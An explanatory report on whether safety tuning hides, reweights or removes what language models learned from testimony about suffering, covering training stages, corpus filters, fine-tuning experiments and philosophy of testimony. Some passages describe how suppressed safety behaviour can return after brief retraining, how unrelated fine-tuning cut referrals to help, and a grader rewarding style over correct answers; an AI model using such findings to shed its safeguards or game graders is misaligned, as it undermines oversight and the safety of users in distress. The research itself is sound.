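# Does safety tuning hide or remove what language models learned about suffering?

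## What would it mean to hide or to remove knowledge about suffering?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text. Some of this text is first-person testimony, such as forum posts about chronic pain, memoirs of illness, and messages from people who no longer want to live. Developers then train the model to answer as a careful assistant. Safety tuning is the part of this later training that aims to make the model refuse, warn or redirect where an answer could do harm. The resulting model usually responds to a description of pain with sympathy and a suggestion to see a doctor, and it seldom sounds like the people who wrote the testimony. The later training may have erased what the model learned from them, made it appear less often in the model's answers, or only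 hidden it behind a different way of speaking.

Whether tuning hides or removes this knowledge matters because people now consult tuned models on decisions in which someone else's suffering is at stake. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI. Of those users, 67% had asked for advice on health, fitness or lifestyle, and 31% had used AI to think about major family matters such as whether to have children. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), people describe working through ethical dilemmas with a chatbot. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) points out that people often turn to chatbots in moments of vulnerability, with no clinician or caregiver involved. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two US studies, with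 695 participants, in which people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. A daughter who asks whether to press her father into another round of chemotherapy needs not only a list of side effects but some idea of what he is likely to feel and want by the third week. A better question would bring that out only if tuning had hidden it rather than removed it.

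### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model's only objective is to predict the next token (a word or word piece) in a text. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of one half incurs a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred incurs a penalty of 4.6. Nobody labels passages as true, kind, or sad. But the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) explains that a model cannot predict how emotionally complex text continues without encoding something about human emotional responses.

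The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "base model" for what pretraining produces. A base model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer people. When the University of New Mexico team gave the prompt "List three causes of World War I" to Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small model from the French company Mistral, the model produced a page from a homework-help website, with user numbers and timestamps.

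Suppose the text is "My back has hurt every day for six years and I can't do this anymore." Sentences like that appear in many kinds of document, so a base model could continue the text in many ways. It might continue in the same voice, describing the job the writer gave up and the friends who stopped calling. It might add a username, a date and a reply from another sufferer, or turn the text into a mattress advertisement. A tuned model treats the sentence as a message and replies to it. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) prints replies of this kind from a long conversation with a user in distress. When the user wrote "I can fix it", the ordinary tuned model said it was "so glad", praised the user's strength and gave the number of the US Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Its next reply again said it was "so glad" and gave the same number.

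Developers turn the base model into the tuned one through post-training, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers, in most cases still by predicting the next token, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes. It learns from these examples to treat "What should I do?" as a request for advice and not the first line of a story. In preference tuning, people (or a model that imitates their judgments) pick the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they pick. The University of New Mexico explainer attributes chatbots' sympathetic acknowledgments and careful hedging to this stage. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then reinforces answers that a program has checked and found correct, for instance in mathematics or code. Developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning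 and agent work, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on reinforcement learning.

According to the same handbook, pretraining gives a model knowledge, fine-tuning gives it form, preference tuning gives it taste, and reinforcement learning gives it judgment. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining. Both claims are about where knowledge comes from, so they don't settle whether later training can damage it.

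### What a model might know about pain

A model could know facts about a condition, such as that shingles can leave nerve pain for months after the rash has healed, or that opioids cause constipation. An exam can test this. A model could also be good at predicting what a person with the condition will say to a doctor, want from a friend, or do the day after a bad night. Testing this requires comparing the model's predictions with what such people say and do.

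On some views, a model might even know something of what pain is like, though there is no agreed test for this. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how models internally represent harm directed at themselves, acknowledges that pain may require conscious experience, which its experiments do not establish in models. Whether testimony can convey what an experience is like to a reader that has never had one is partly a philosophical question.

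Someone can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A medical student may know all the facts and still misjudge the patient, and a nurse with thirty years of experience may predict patients very well without ever having been seriously ill. Tuning could therefore damage one kind and leave another intact, and a benchmark of medical questions would not detect that a model had become worse at predicting patients.

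### Hidden, reweighted or removed

Suppose a model has read thousands of accounts of chronic pain in which people do too much on a good day and then spend the next day or two in bed. A woman writes that her sister went dancing on Saturday, then cancelled lunch on Sunday because of her back, and asks whether her sister is exaggerating. The tuned model replies that this sounds hard for both of them and that open communication helps, but it doesn't mention this common pattern, which bears on her question.

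If the knowledge is **hidden**, it is absent from default answers but easy to recover. The woman asks instead for the sister's diary of that weekend, and in it the sister wakes on Sunday unable to tie her shoes and is not surprised. A few worked examples in the prompt might also recover the knowledge; Raschka notes that prompting can reveal more of a base model's pretrained ability without changing its weights. Brief retraining would work too, even on material that never mentions pain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reports an argument by Jain and colleagues that safety tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place. Later training on unrelated tasks can then accidentally bring back the suppressed behaviour.

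**Reweighted** knowledge still appears by default, but less often. If a hundred people sent the woman's question, three might get an explanation of the good-day pattern, compared with twenty before tuning. The diary prompt or a little retraining would make the explanation more common.

**Removed** knowledge is knowledge that a developer would have to teach again. The model still writes the diary in a fluent first person, but Sunday is like any other day, or the pain arrives at random. Retraining on diaries about other subjects restores the voice without the pattern. Only accounts of pain bring the pattern back, and the model needs about as many of them as a model that had never read any. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets this standard for completely removing an ability, which is that restoring it should be about as hard as creating it from nothing.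 *DETER* (2026) likewise judges suppression by how much retraining it takes to bring a subject back.

On paper, preference tuning only reweights. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for post-training, gives the usual objective: maximise the reward of a reply, minus a constant β times the KL divergence between the model in training and the model as it stood before this stage. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another; zero means they are identical.) The best possible solution gives each reply y to a prompt x the probability

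π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the earlier model and r is the reward. Each old probability gets a multiplier that grows with the reward, so no reply that was possible before becomes impossible.

How reassuring this is depends on β. Suppose the earlier model explained the good-day pattern in 20% of replies and offered only comfort in the other 80%, and comfort scores one point higher. With β at 0.5, the explanation falls to about 3% of replies. With β at 0.05, it falls to about one reply in two billion, and nobody would see it without changing the prompt. The difference between reweighting and hiding is therefore one of degree. The formula also does not rule out removal, because real training only approximates the ideal solution and each update alters weights that the model uses for other things.

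The woman with the sister would see the same reply in all three cases, so a changed answer alone doesn't show which case applies. Repeating the question helps only somewhat, because a hundred replies without the pattern are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a model that mentions it about 3% of the time. Rewording the question can make removed knowledge seem to be still there. A prompt that describes a good day and then a cancelled lunch gives away half the pattern, and a capable model may guess the rest from general knowledge. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a study of transferring safety training from one model to another, states that its results describe behaviour under particular tests and do not guarantee that hazardous knowledge is completely gone.

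### Separating safety tuning from the rest of post-training

Even a clear loss between a base model and a tuned one would not show that safety tuning caused it, because other parts of post-training could have done so. Most studies compare only these two endpoints. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), for example, compared base and fully tuned versions of three model families for expressions of distress in their output. Base models have not been trained to reply to chat messages, so the researchers supplied the first part of each reply and had every model continue it. This addresses the difference in format, but the comparison still cannot show which part of post-training changed how the models express distress.

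The part of tuning that changes how a model talks about suffering may have nothing to do with safety. When Zhou and colleagues collected example answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, they automatically dropped those written in the first person, with words such as "I" and "my", because a helpful assistant does not write that way. Training on such data could teach a model to stop talking like someone in pain, even if the data contained no refusals. Only 13 of their 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malevolent requests, yet the tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts.

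The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models as they stood after every training stage, so the effects of each stage can be examined separately. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, and counted unsafe answers. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the ordinary chat version, the rate was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose with preference tuning, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, but that stage also taught the model most of how to behave as an assistant.

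Latif and colleagues also tested versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The version trained to follow precise instructions gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time, and the version trained on a general mix of tasks did so 55.7% of the time. Training with some other stated purpose can apparently change safety behaviour a lot, in either direction. Preference tuning also has mixed effects. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that, in the same model family, it raised both the number of supported factual claims and the number of refusals.

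The base model is also an imperfect baseline for measuring what post-training changes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes deliberately adding instruction data and written-out reasoning late in the base model's training, to prepare it for post-training. The base model may therefore already have some of the assistant's manner.

An experiment in *Tulu 3* comes closest to isolating the safety step. The developers fine-tuned Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B once with their full set of examples and once without the safety examples. Leaving those out cut the safety score from 93.1 to 74.7, but the score on MMLU, a broad exam, only went from 62.1 to 62.0, and the score on PopQA, a trivia test, from 29.3 to 29.5. This is decent evidence that safety examples don't affect factual recall, at least in a small model at one stage of training. However, GPT-4o, which is itself safety-tuned,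 wrote many of the remaining answers, so training on them may have passed on some of its caution. A larger limitation is that MMLU and PopQA measure factual knowledge, and the experiment didn't test whether the safety examples made the model worse at predicting what a person in pain will say or do.

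## What can a model learn about suffering from people's accounts?

Safety tuning can hide or remove only what a model learned in pretraining. What it learned about suffering depends on which accounts were in the training text and on how much of an experience people can put into words.

### Which accounts reach the model

Many pretraining corpora mix pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with books, academic papers, code, and medical and legal documents, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The web pages can include blogs and forum posts about illness, and the books can include memoirs. Developers usually filter the raw crawl to remove junk and offensive material, but the filters can also remove people's accounts of suffering.

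The filters used to build a training corpus can remove accounts of suffering. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined both the contents of C4, a corpus of English web pages from April 2019, and what its filters removed. C4 drops every line that has fewer than three words or lacks a punctuation mark at the end, and every page with fewer than five sentences. People in distress don't always write in finished sentences. A forum post that reads "day 9 after the funeral / still cant sleep / his coat is on the hook" would lose all three lines because none ends with a punctuation mark.

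The blocklist is cruder because it removes a whole page if the page contains a single word from a list originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene completions. The list includes "sex", so if a woman writes that sex has hurt since her surgery, the blocklist removes her whole page. It may also remove a man's account of childhood abuse. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text. The average removed page was therefore more than three times as long as the average page that stayed. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word, so long personal narratives are more likely to be removed than short ones.

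Dodge and colleagues took a sample of 100,000 pages that a blocklist had removed from C4 and sorted them into 50 groups by topic. Groups of largely sexual pages made up only 31% of the sample, and other groups dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. According to an automatic dialect classifier, the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Almost 98% of the remaining pages were in White-aligned English. C4 also has just 3.4% as many pages hosted in India as in the United States, although hosting is a rough guide to where a writer lives. A model trained on C4 would therefore have far more evidence of how some people describe pain than of how others do.

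Quality filters are another common method. They score each page, often by how closely it resembles a collection that developers regard as good. *AboutMe* (2024) used web authors' descriptions of themselves to study whose pages these filters keep. Some filters were more likely to keep pages on topics such as news and media, and so favoured people in some social roles over others. *Data Caricatures* (2025), an audit of African American Language in 12 corpora, contrasts the highly educational pages that the corpus FineWeb-Edu strictly prioritises with diverse everyday language. A filter for educational pages would probably give a hospital's page on grief a high score and a widow's blog a lower one.

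These audits don't show how much testimony survives. Dodge and colleagues did not count accounts of illness, grief or abuse, and the other two audits concern dialect and writers' social roles. C4 alone still has hundreds of millions of pages, so it would be surprising if accounts of common kinds of suffering, such as back pain or bereavement, were missing. Accounts of rare conditions are more likely to be missing, as are accounts of experiences that are hard to describe without a blocklisted word.

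Filters remove text before the base model is trained, so comparing the base model with the tuned one would show no difference in what they learned from that text, and no prompt would recover it. Someone who had used only the tuned model could easily blame its safety training for a gap that a word list caused.

### What the use of words carries about the body

The accounts that do get through consist only of words, and a language model has no body to compare them with. Psychologists can test how much words alone convey about the body. For the Lancaster sensorimotor norms, 3,500 people rated 39,707 English words for how strongly each relates to six senses and to actions with five parts of the body. One of the senses is interoception, the sense of what is happening inside the body, which includes pain and nausea.

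*Words that make SENSE* (2026) tried to predict these ratings from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. It mapped the embeddings of more than 34,000 of the words onto the 11 ratings. It also cites several earlier studies that found correlations between embeddings and people's bodily, perceptual and inner experience. *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026) fitted simple regressions to some of its ratings and checked the predictions on words it had held back. It used plain embeddings because a modern language model may have trained on images as well, or on the published ratings. The same concern applies to studies that compare a language model's own ratings with people's, such as *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023).

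When embeddings trained only on text predict people's ratings for new words, the text must carry some information about the body. But that information is limited. You can tell from a rating that people associate "nausea" with the inside of the body, but not that someone in the middle of chemotherapy leaves the kitchen when the onions go into the pan. A model could learn that only from accounts of what people do. Large language models process words in context, and researchers have found a direction for pain inside base models, so they probably learn much more than these embedding studies can show.

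### What a few hundred reactions can teach

People who write about their suffering often describe particular moments, such as when something went wrong and what they thought about it. A model would learn much more from these moments if it could infer the beliefs behind them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested whether models can do this, using the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's immediate thoughts, their rules for living, how they cope, what they notice and remember, and how they explain events.

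The team adapted 173 everyday situations from a psychiatrist's clinical cases and paired them with questions such as "What went through your mind?" For each of 343 pairs, GPT-4o wrote six short first-person answers, each from the viewpoint of someone with a different belief about themselves: that they were worthless, unlovable, incapable, or the opposite of one of these. At most 1.2% of the answers contained words that named the belief.

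The researchers trained ten open models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, on these answers. All ten had already been through post-training. The researchers kept the models' original weights fixed and trained a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, for each belief.

The test was a questionnaire by clinicians with 96 situations, each followed by six possible replies, one per belief. The models didn't write anything. For each reply r to a situation and question c, the researchers computed

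score(r | c) = (1/|r|) · Σₜ log p(rₜ | c, r₍<ₜ₎)

which is the average log-probability of the reply's tokens, and counted the reply with the highest score as the model's choice. Dividing by the length |r| stops short replies from winning just because they are short.

The models were trained only on immediate thoughts, but their choices also changed on questions about rules for living, coping, memory and the causes of events. On the five kinds of question left out of training, the models initially chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average, which is inevitable with six options. After training, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time. The increase appeared in every model and for every kind of question. Training on neutral answers to the same situations did not produce this increase, although it did make the models choose "worthy" more often.

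Wu and colleagues tested whether models trained on gloomy answers had learned specific beliefs or only a gloomy tone. They fitted a regression that predicts how much each reply gained, on a logarithmic scale, from whether it expressed the trained belief and whether it shared that belief's emotional tone. The coefficient was 0.36 for the belief and 0.18 for the tone. Because the researchers coded tone as +1 or −1, going from the wrong tone to the right one adds 0.36. If they coded the belief in the usual way, as 1 or 0, expressing the right belief adds about 0.36 more, which is hard to explain if the models had learned only a tone. However, training on "unlovable" raised "worthless" replies more than "unlovable" ones. Among the negative beliefs, these two were also the pair that clinicians confused most often when sorting the replies.

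The models learned from the same sentences even when these came from someone else, though they learned less. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rise was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of a man named Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Judgments about Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed by similar amounts. This matters for pretraining because a model then learns mostly from other people's words.

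Models trained on "incapable" answers gave about as many correct answers to factual questions as models trained on "capable" ones. But when "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both versions could answer. As a side effect, the training had made them less likely to give answers they still had, even though only three of the 173 situations involved knowing or being tested. Safety tuning also teaches a model how to present itself, so it might have similar side effects on what the model says about pain.

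Training on the neutral answers, which taught the model to speak as an ordinary person, also made Llama-3.1-8B suggest seeking help 33 percentage points less often when replying to users in distress. The drop was 23 points in Qwen3-8B and 10 points in a Gemma model, though the Gemma figure is uncertain. The models still refused at least 94% of harmful requests. Small models, at least, seem to easily lose the habit of referring people to professionals, even when they keep refusing harmful requests.

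It is less clear how far the results apply to real testimony. GPT-4o wrote the training text to fit Beck's theory, which real people fit less neatly. When 515 adults took a shorter version of the questionnaire, those who picked a negative belief for one kind of question were hardly more likely to pick the same belief for other kinds than to pick a different negative one. (Few of them were depressed, so patients might be more consistent.) The trained models also expressed their trained belief no more strongly in situations that concerned it, whereas someone who feels incapable would presumably mind a failed exam more than a late bus. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply got after the bare prompt "Say something.", only 6.1 points of Llama-3.1-8B's rise remained, and the effect no longer singled out the belief that the model had been trained on.

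The biggest limitation is that a small amount of added training can show what such text can teach a model, but not what pretraining taught it. The added training may not even have taught the models much that was new. They had already trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and the 343 answers might only have pointed them to a pattern they already had. Consistent with this, the most effective prompts shifted the models' choices by 6.7 to 21.4 points without any added training. That is weak evidence, however, because the prompts that described a persona named some of the patterns in the questionnaire.

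### Whether testimony conveys what suffering is like

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can learn from words what pain is like.

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, it seems obvious that she learns something. Since she already had all the physical information, Jackson concluded that there must be more to know. He thought the argument worked just as well for bodily sensations, and listed "the hurtfulness of pains" among the things that physical information leaves out.

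A language model trains on what people write about their own pain, so Jackson's example of Fred is a closer match than Mary, who studied physiology. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees one red, and perhaps he has often tried to teach his friends the difference without success. Jackson argues that if surgeons could give other people Fred's visual system, those people would be excited to find out at last what the extra colour is like, which Fred's explanations had evidently not told them.

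Jackson also argued that the felt quality of pain might have no effect on the physical world. On this view, events in the brain cause both the hurtfulness and the words "It hurts". The hurtfulness would then not affect anything a sufferer writes, and a model that knew nothing of it could still predict those words perfectly. Jackson later withdrew the knowledge argument in *Postscript on Qualia*, arguing that in our world one could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical information.

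David Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, agreed that no lesson can teach someone the taste of Vegemite, but denied that the lesson leaves out information. He argued that knowing what an experience is like means being able to recognise it, imagine it, and predict one's own behaviour by imagining it. Someone who knows the taste can tell whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. This account explains why lessons fail, and does so without assuming a special kind of fact. Lewis compared people to a machine that combines a data bank with a device that makes a template of every pattern it is exposed to. Such a machine could store a full description of a pattern and still lack the template it needs to recognise that pattern.

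Defenders of this view disagree about which abilities matter. Lewis's *What Experience Teaches* (1988) lists remembering, imagining and recognising, but *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* points out that others think imagining is enough. The view has a practical advantage for studying language models, because researchers can test abilities one at a time. For example, they could test whether a model can predict if a patient will agree to a second round of treatment, which is a bit like Lewis's example of predicting whether you would accept a second helping of food. But Lewis meant predictions that people make about themselves by imagining the experience, and a model might predict the patient's choice correctly from thousands of reports without imagining anything.

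L. A. Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) uses the example of Mary in an argument about major life choices. Paul argues that people without children can't know what having a child will be like for them, because they have experienced nothing similar enough. They therefore can't put even a rough value on the experience or choose rationally on that basis. Having the child may also change what they care about. Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) explains why descriptions fall short, using the example of describing the sky without colour words to someone who has never seen colour. Metaphors and poems work by comparison with experiences the reader has had. If language models have no experiences, they have nothing to compare such descriptions with.

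Paul allows that friends and relatives may be able to tell you "what it was like for others". In Paul's view, you could know the odds of joy and stress in advance and still not know the particular character of the experience. But a daughter deciding about her father's chemotherapy would find the odds very useful. She would want to know how many people in his state wish by the third week that they had refused, and how many are later glad they went on. Accounts written afterwards can record these changes of mind, which neither she nor her father can easily foresee. The accounts are a biased sample, though, because they leave out patients who died before they could write one.

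Yuri Cath (2018) makes a more direct case for testimony in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*. People keep turning to books such as Karl Marlantes's *What It Is Like to Go to War*, and Cath doubts we could explain this if readers learned nothing about what war is like. He distinguishes three standards of such knowledge. A veteran who knows from experience how war feels meets the gold standard. An ambulance officer who has never been to war can meet the silver standard if a veteran's account shows her which of her own experiences are similar and she uses them to think about how war feels. Someone who knows true statements about how war feels but has no similar experience to draw on meets only the bronze standard. In Cath's view, stories can provide silver and bronze knowledge but never gold.

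Cath argues against Paul that people may not need gold to put a rough value on an experience, because different experiences share many felt qualities. *Expecting the Unexpected* similarly argues that resemblances to past experiences often give people enough partial knowledge to estimate how desirable a new one would be. Neither reply helps a reader with no past experiences. Text can give language models bronze at best, unless they have feelings of their own.

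But bronze knowledge comes in degrees. In one of Cath's examples, two people who have never been to war both study soldiers' guilt and shame, and only one of them also studies the comradeship and elation. She knows better what war is like because she knows more true answers to the question "What is war like?" *Knowing what it's like* (2023) likewise argues that such knowledge ranges from approximate to exact. A model trained without most accounts of abuse would know fewer true answers about what abuse is like than one trained with them. If tuning then erased what the model had learned about the pattern of good and bad days in chronic pain, it would know fewer true answers still. Researchers could measure that loss without first settling whether the model feels anything.

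## Which words does tuning change?

Researchers can look for such a loss by checking, word by word, which words in a tuned model's replies the base model would also have chosen. They have done this mainly to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that tuning teaches a model little more than a format and a style. If the hypothesis is right, whatever the model learned from people's accounts of pain should still be there after tuning.

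### A model tuned on 1,000 examples

Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2023. Under this hypothesis, a model's knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining, and tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue many kinds of document, and tuning would mostly select the kind in which a helpful assistant answers a question. A developer should need only a small number of examples for this tuning.

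LIMA is Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model LLaMA, trained further on 1,000 prompts with careful answers, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 new prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer or saw no difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. It could hold a conversation even though none of its examples was one, and adding 30 conversations to the training data made it much better at this.

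So a base model needs very little training to adopt an assistant's manner, but this is limited evidence about whether tuning removes knowledge. The hypothesis predicts that a few examples will be enough, but they could be enough even if it were false. LIMA was also tuned on too few examples to lose much of what LLaMA had learned. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay from an AI newsletter, puts the rough industry norm at a million prompts for the instruction-tuning stage alone. LIMA might have kept everything LLaMA had learned about grief, while a commercial model tuned on a thousand times as many examples had lost some of it. The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that it doesn't precisely define "knowledge" or "capabilities".

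### Ranking the tuned model's words

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence. They had a tuned model reply to a prompt by choosing its most probable token at every step. At each position in the reply, they gave the base model the prompt and the reply up to that point, and checked where the tuned model's token ranked by probability among the base model's possible next tokens. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first and shifted if it ranked fourth or lower. If it ranked second or third, they called the position marginal, because the base model might well have chosen that token too.

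They ran this test on 1,000 prompts with the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and its chat version. On average, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were in the base model's top three, leaving 7.8% shifted. They also compared three pairs of models of this size. Llama 2 was paired with its chat version, which had gone through preference tuning, and with Vicuna, which had only imitated example answers. The third pair was the French company Mistral's base model and its instruction-tuned version. They reported that 5% to 7% of tokens shifted across the three pairs, and many of the same words shifted in each.

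Most of these words carry little information. Some open a reply politely, such as "Thank", "Hello" and "glad". Others set up a list, such as "Here" (as in "Here are some") and the numeral 1. Others are typical of safety training, including "However", "Instead", "sorry", "cannot" and the first part of "apologize". The first part of "Remember" often introduces a closing reminder. But when someone asked for the smallest breed of dog, the word "Chihuahua" and most of the words about its size were unshifted. The base model could answer the question fluently if the researchers began its reply with "Thank you for asking! The".

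The KL divergence between the two models' predictions also fell as the reply went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's token ranked, on average, among the base model's top five. By the end of a reply, the base model could give the tuned model's tokens a probability close to 1. Part of the fall in divergence is expected, because the base model's predictions are conditioned on the tuned model's reply so far. After three sentences of cheerful, numbered advice, a good text predictor will predict more of the same. Much of the effect of safety training in particular is on the opening tokens.

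### What base models can do with a few examples

If the main thing a base model lacks is the manner of an assistant, a prompt should be able to supply it. Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, uses a prompt of about 670 words, with general instructions and three example questions with answers. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, detailed points and a closing summary. GPT-4 scored the replies to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the replies to 200 harmful prompts for safety. The averages were as follows.

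| Base model | No examples | Three plain examples | Three styled examples | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 3.18 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | not given | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With styled examples and no change to their weights, the two stronger base models scored higher than their tuned versions. Plain examples helped much less, so most of the gain came from the examples' style.

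In one of the styled examples, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. In Lin and colleagues' answer, the assistant says it is sorry to hear that, declines to help, recommends talking to someone trusted about feeling angry or hurt, and reminds the user that violence is not a solution. With the styled examples in its prompt, Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29. With eight examples it reached 4.97, but all its other scores fell.

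With this prompt, a base model might well give the woman with the sister the same sympathetic but empty answer as a tuned model, even though it still has everything it learned in pretraining. But URIAL shows only that it is easy to make a base model act like an assistant, not that the woman can easily get from an assistant back to what people with chronic pain have written.

The scores themselves may be unreliable, because a model that grades answers can reward style over substance. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems, then had GPT-4o pick the better of their answers to new maths problems. GPT-4o picked the LIMA-trained copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained copy's 0.24% of the time, even though the LIMA-trained copy got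 only 14.7% of the problems right and the maths-trained copy got 46.5%. If GPT-4o can misjudge maths problems, which have right answers, it would be unwise to trust such a grader on whether a reply shows an understanding of someone's grief.

### Can a few words decide the content?

Tuning could change more than style even if it changes only 5% to 8% of the words and most of those are words like "Hello". The base model ranks each word given the words the tuned model has already chosen, so the rankings don't show what the base model would have written on its own.

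Suppose a man writes that his doctors can't cure his nerve pain and asks what the next few years will be like. A tuned model writes a 200-token reply in which 5% of the tokens, or ten, are shifted. Nine are harmless: words of greeting, list markers, and the "Remember" before the last sentence. The reply begins by describing what people in his position often lose, such as sleep, work, and friends who get tired of hearing about the pain. The other shifted token, "However", comes after about 70 tokens, and the rest of the reply is about support groups, pacing, and people who go on to live full lives.

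At that point the base model ranked "You" first and "However" sixth. From "You", it might have continued "You stop making plans more than a day ahead." After "However", though, the base model also predicted reassurance, and it ranked "many", "people" and "find" just as the tuned model did. By this comparison the models agree on 95% of the words, although that one word determined what the last 130 tokens were about. Both continuations could be true and useful to the man, but only the one beginning with "You" would tell him about no longer planning more than a day ahead.

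Lin and colleagues describe a real case that may work the same way. They asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. The Mistral base model, given the styled examples, correctly answered that it was now called Meta. The tuned Mistral model answered, "No, Facebook did not change its name." Almost any competent model would predict most of that sentence after the word "No", so a count of shifted words could include only one, even though the whole reply is false.

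Ranks can also hide a large change in probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reply has reached the words "Over time, many people". The base model gives 40% to "learn", as in "learn to pace themselves", and 35% to "stop", as in "stop telling anyone". The tuned model gives 97% to "learn" and 0.5% to "stop". "Stop" has become 70 times less likely, which this report calls heavy reweighting, but the method would count the position as unshifted because "learn" ranks first in both models.

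Small changes also multiply. If π is the tuned model and π₀ the base model, the relative probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is the product of the ratios at each token:

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) = Πₜ [ π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ]

If the base and tuned models gave the same probabilities to 190 tokens of a 200-token reply, and the tuned model gave each of the other ten a probability of 40% where the base model gave 2%, the tuned model would be 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, times as likely to write that exact reply. This ratio exaggerates the difference between the models, since the base model could express the same thoughts in other words. Still, the models could agree on 95% of the tokens and almost never give the same answer.

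There is experimental evidence that a few words can matter this much, though it comes from mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. The team measured the difference at each token with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of 0.69. In one trained version, more than 98% of positions had a divergence near zero. The team then let the base model write, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two diverged by more than a set amount. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised the share of correct answers on a 2024 competition from 8% to over 25%, matching the trained model. When the team let the trained model write and substituted about 29 of the base model's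 tokens per solution, its accuracy fell to 8%. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have seen no difference between the two choices.

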